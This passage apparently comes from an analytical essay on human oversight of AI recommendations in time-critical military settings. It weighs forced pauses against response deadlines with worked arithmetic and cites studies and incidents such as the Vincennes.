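Research on waiting times also suggests that a pause can be too short or too long. In the work reviewed by *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people skimmed when too little slowed them down and felt burdened when too much did. Very short waits could also lead to errors, because people rushed to match the computer's pace.

Designers should also require the pause before operators approve a recommendation, not before they veto one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with emissions data in which people were less likely to make corrections when doing so took extra effort.

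### A pause inside a window of seconds

None of these experiments combined a forced pause with a deadline after which the system acts, but the times they report are discouraging. The air traffic controllers at Shannon had a 15-second window, and even rejecting advice took them only about seven seconds. Buçinca's 30-second wait is twice as long as that window, and Swaroop's 14 extra seconds would nearly have filled it. Deciding first would presumably take less time in a simpler task, but nobody has measured how much less.

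A forced pause can improve an operator's judgement but still worsen the outcome if it leaves her too little time to respond. In the earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 recommendations, 58 of the 100 wrong ones went ahead under management by exception, because the operator approved 18 and left 40 unanswered. Suppose a pause halves the share of wrong recommendations she approves, from 30% to 15% of those she answers, but increases the number of wrong ones left unanswered to 60. She then approves only 6 of the 40 she answers, but the total number of wrong actions that go ahead rises to 66.

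Under management by consent, the same pause would cut wrong actions from 18 to 6, but it would also cause more right actions to lapse. If the share of right recommendations she leaves unanswered rises from 20% to 40%, she loses 360 of them instead of 180. A pause is therefore much safer when silence means no action, but even then it is useful only if the lost actions can wait.

Designers could partly avoid this problem by putting the pause before the window opens. An operator who is already watching a vehicle could mark it as military, civilian or unclear while the software is still analysing it, and the recommendation and countdown would appear afterwards. She would then form her own judgement without using any of her time to veto. This would work less well for a missile that appears without warning, because she would have nothing to judge beforehand. Cao's results also suggest that an operator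 with only a few seconds to revise will mostly keep her first answer, whether or not the software is right.

Rastogi and colleagues also tried pausing only when the software's confidence was low. This saves time on routine cases, but people then spend the least time checking the software's high-confidence errors. It would not have helped a Patriot crew whose system had misclassified an aircraft with high confidence.

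When operators have this little time, making the evidence quicker to check may help more than making them wait. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Showing source data narrowed the gap between Israeli soldiers' willingness to act on human intelligence and their willingness to act on machine intelligence. An operator with fifteen seconds can't read three reports, but she could take in one fact that bears directly on the recommendation, such as a steadily rising altitude shown beside a label identifying the aircraft as attacking. The officers on the *Vincennes* had to look for the altitude on a separate readout.
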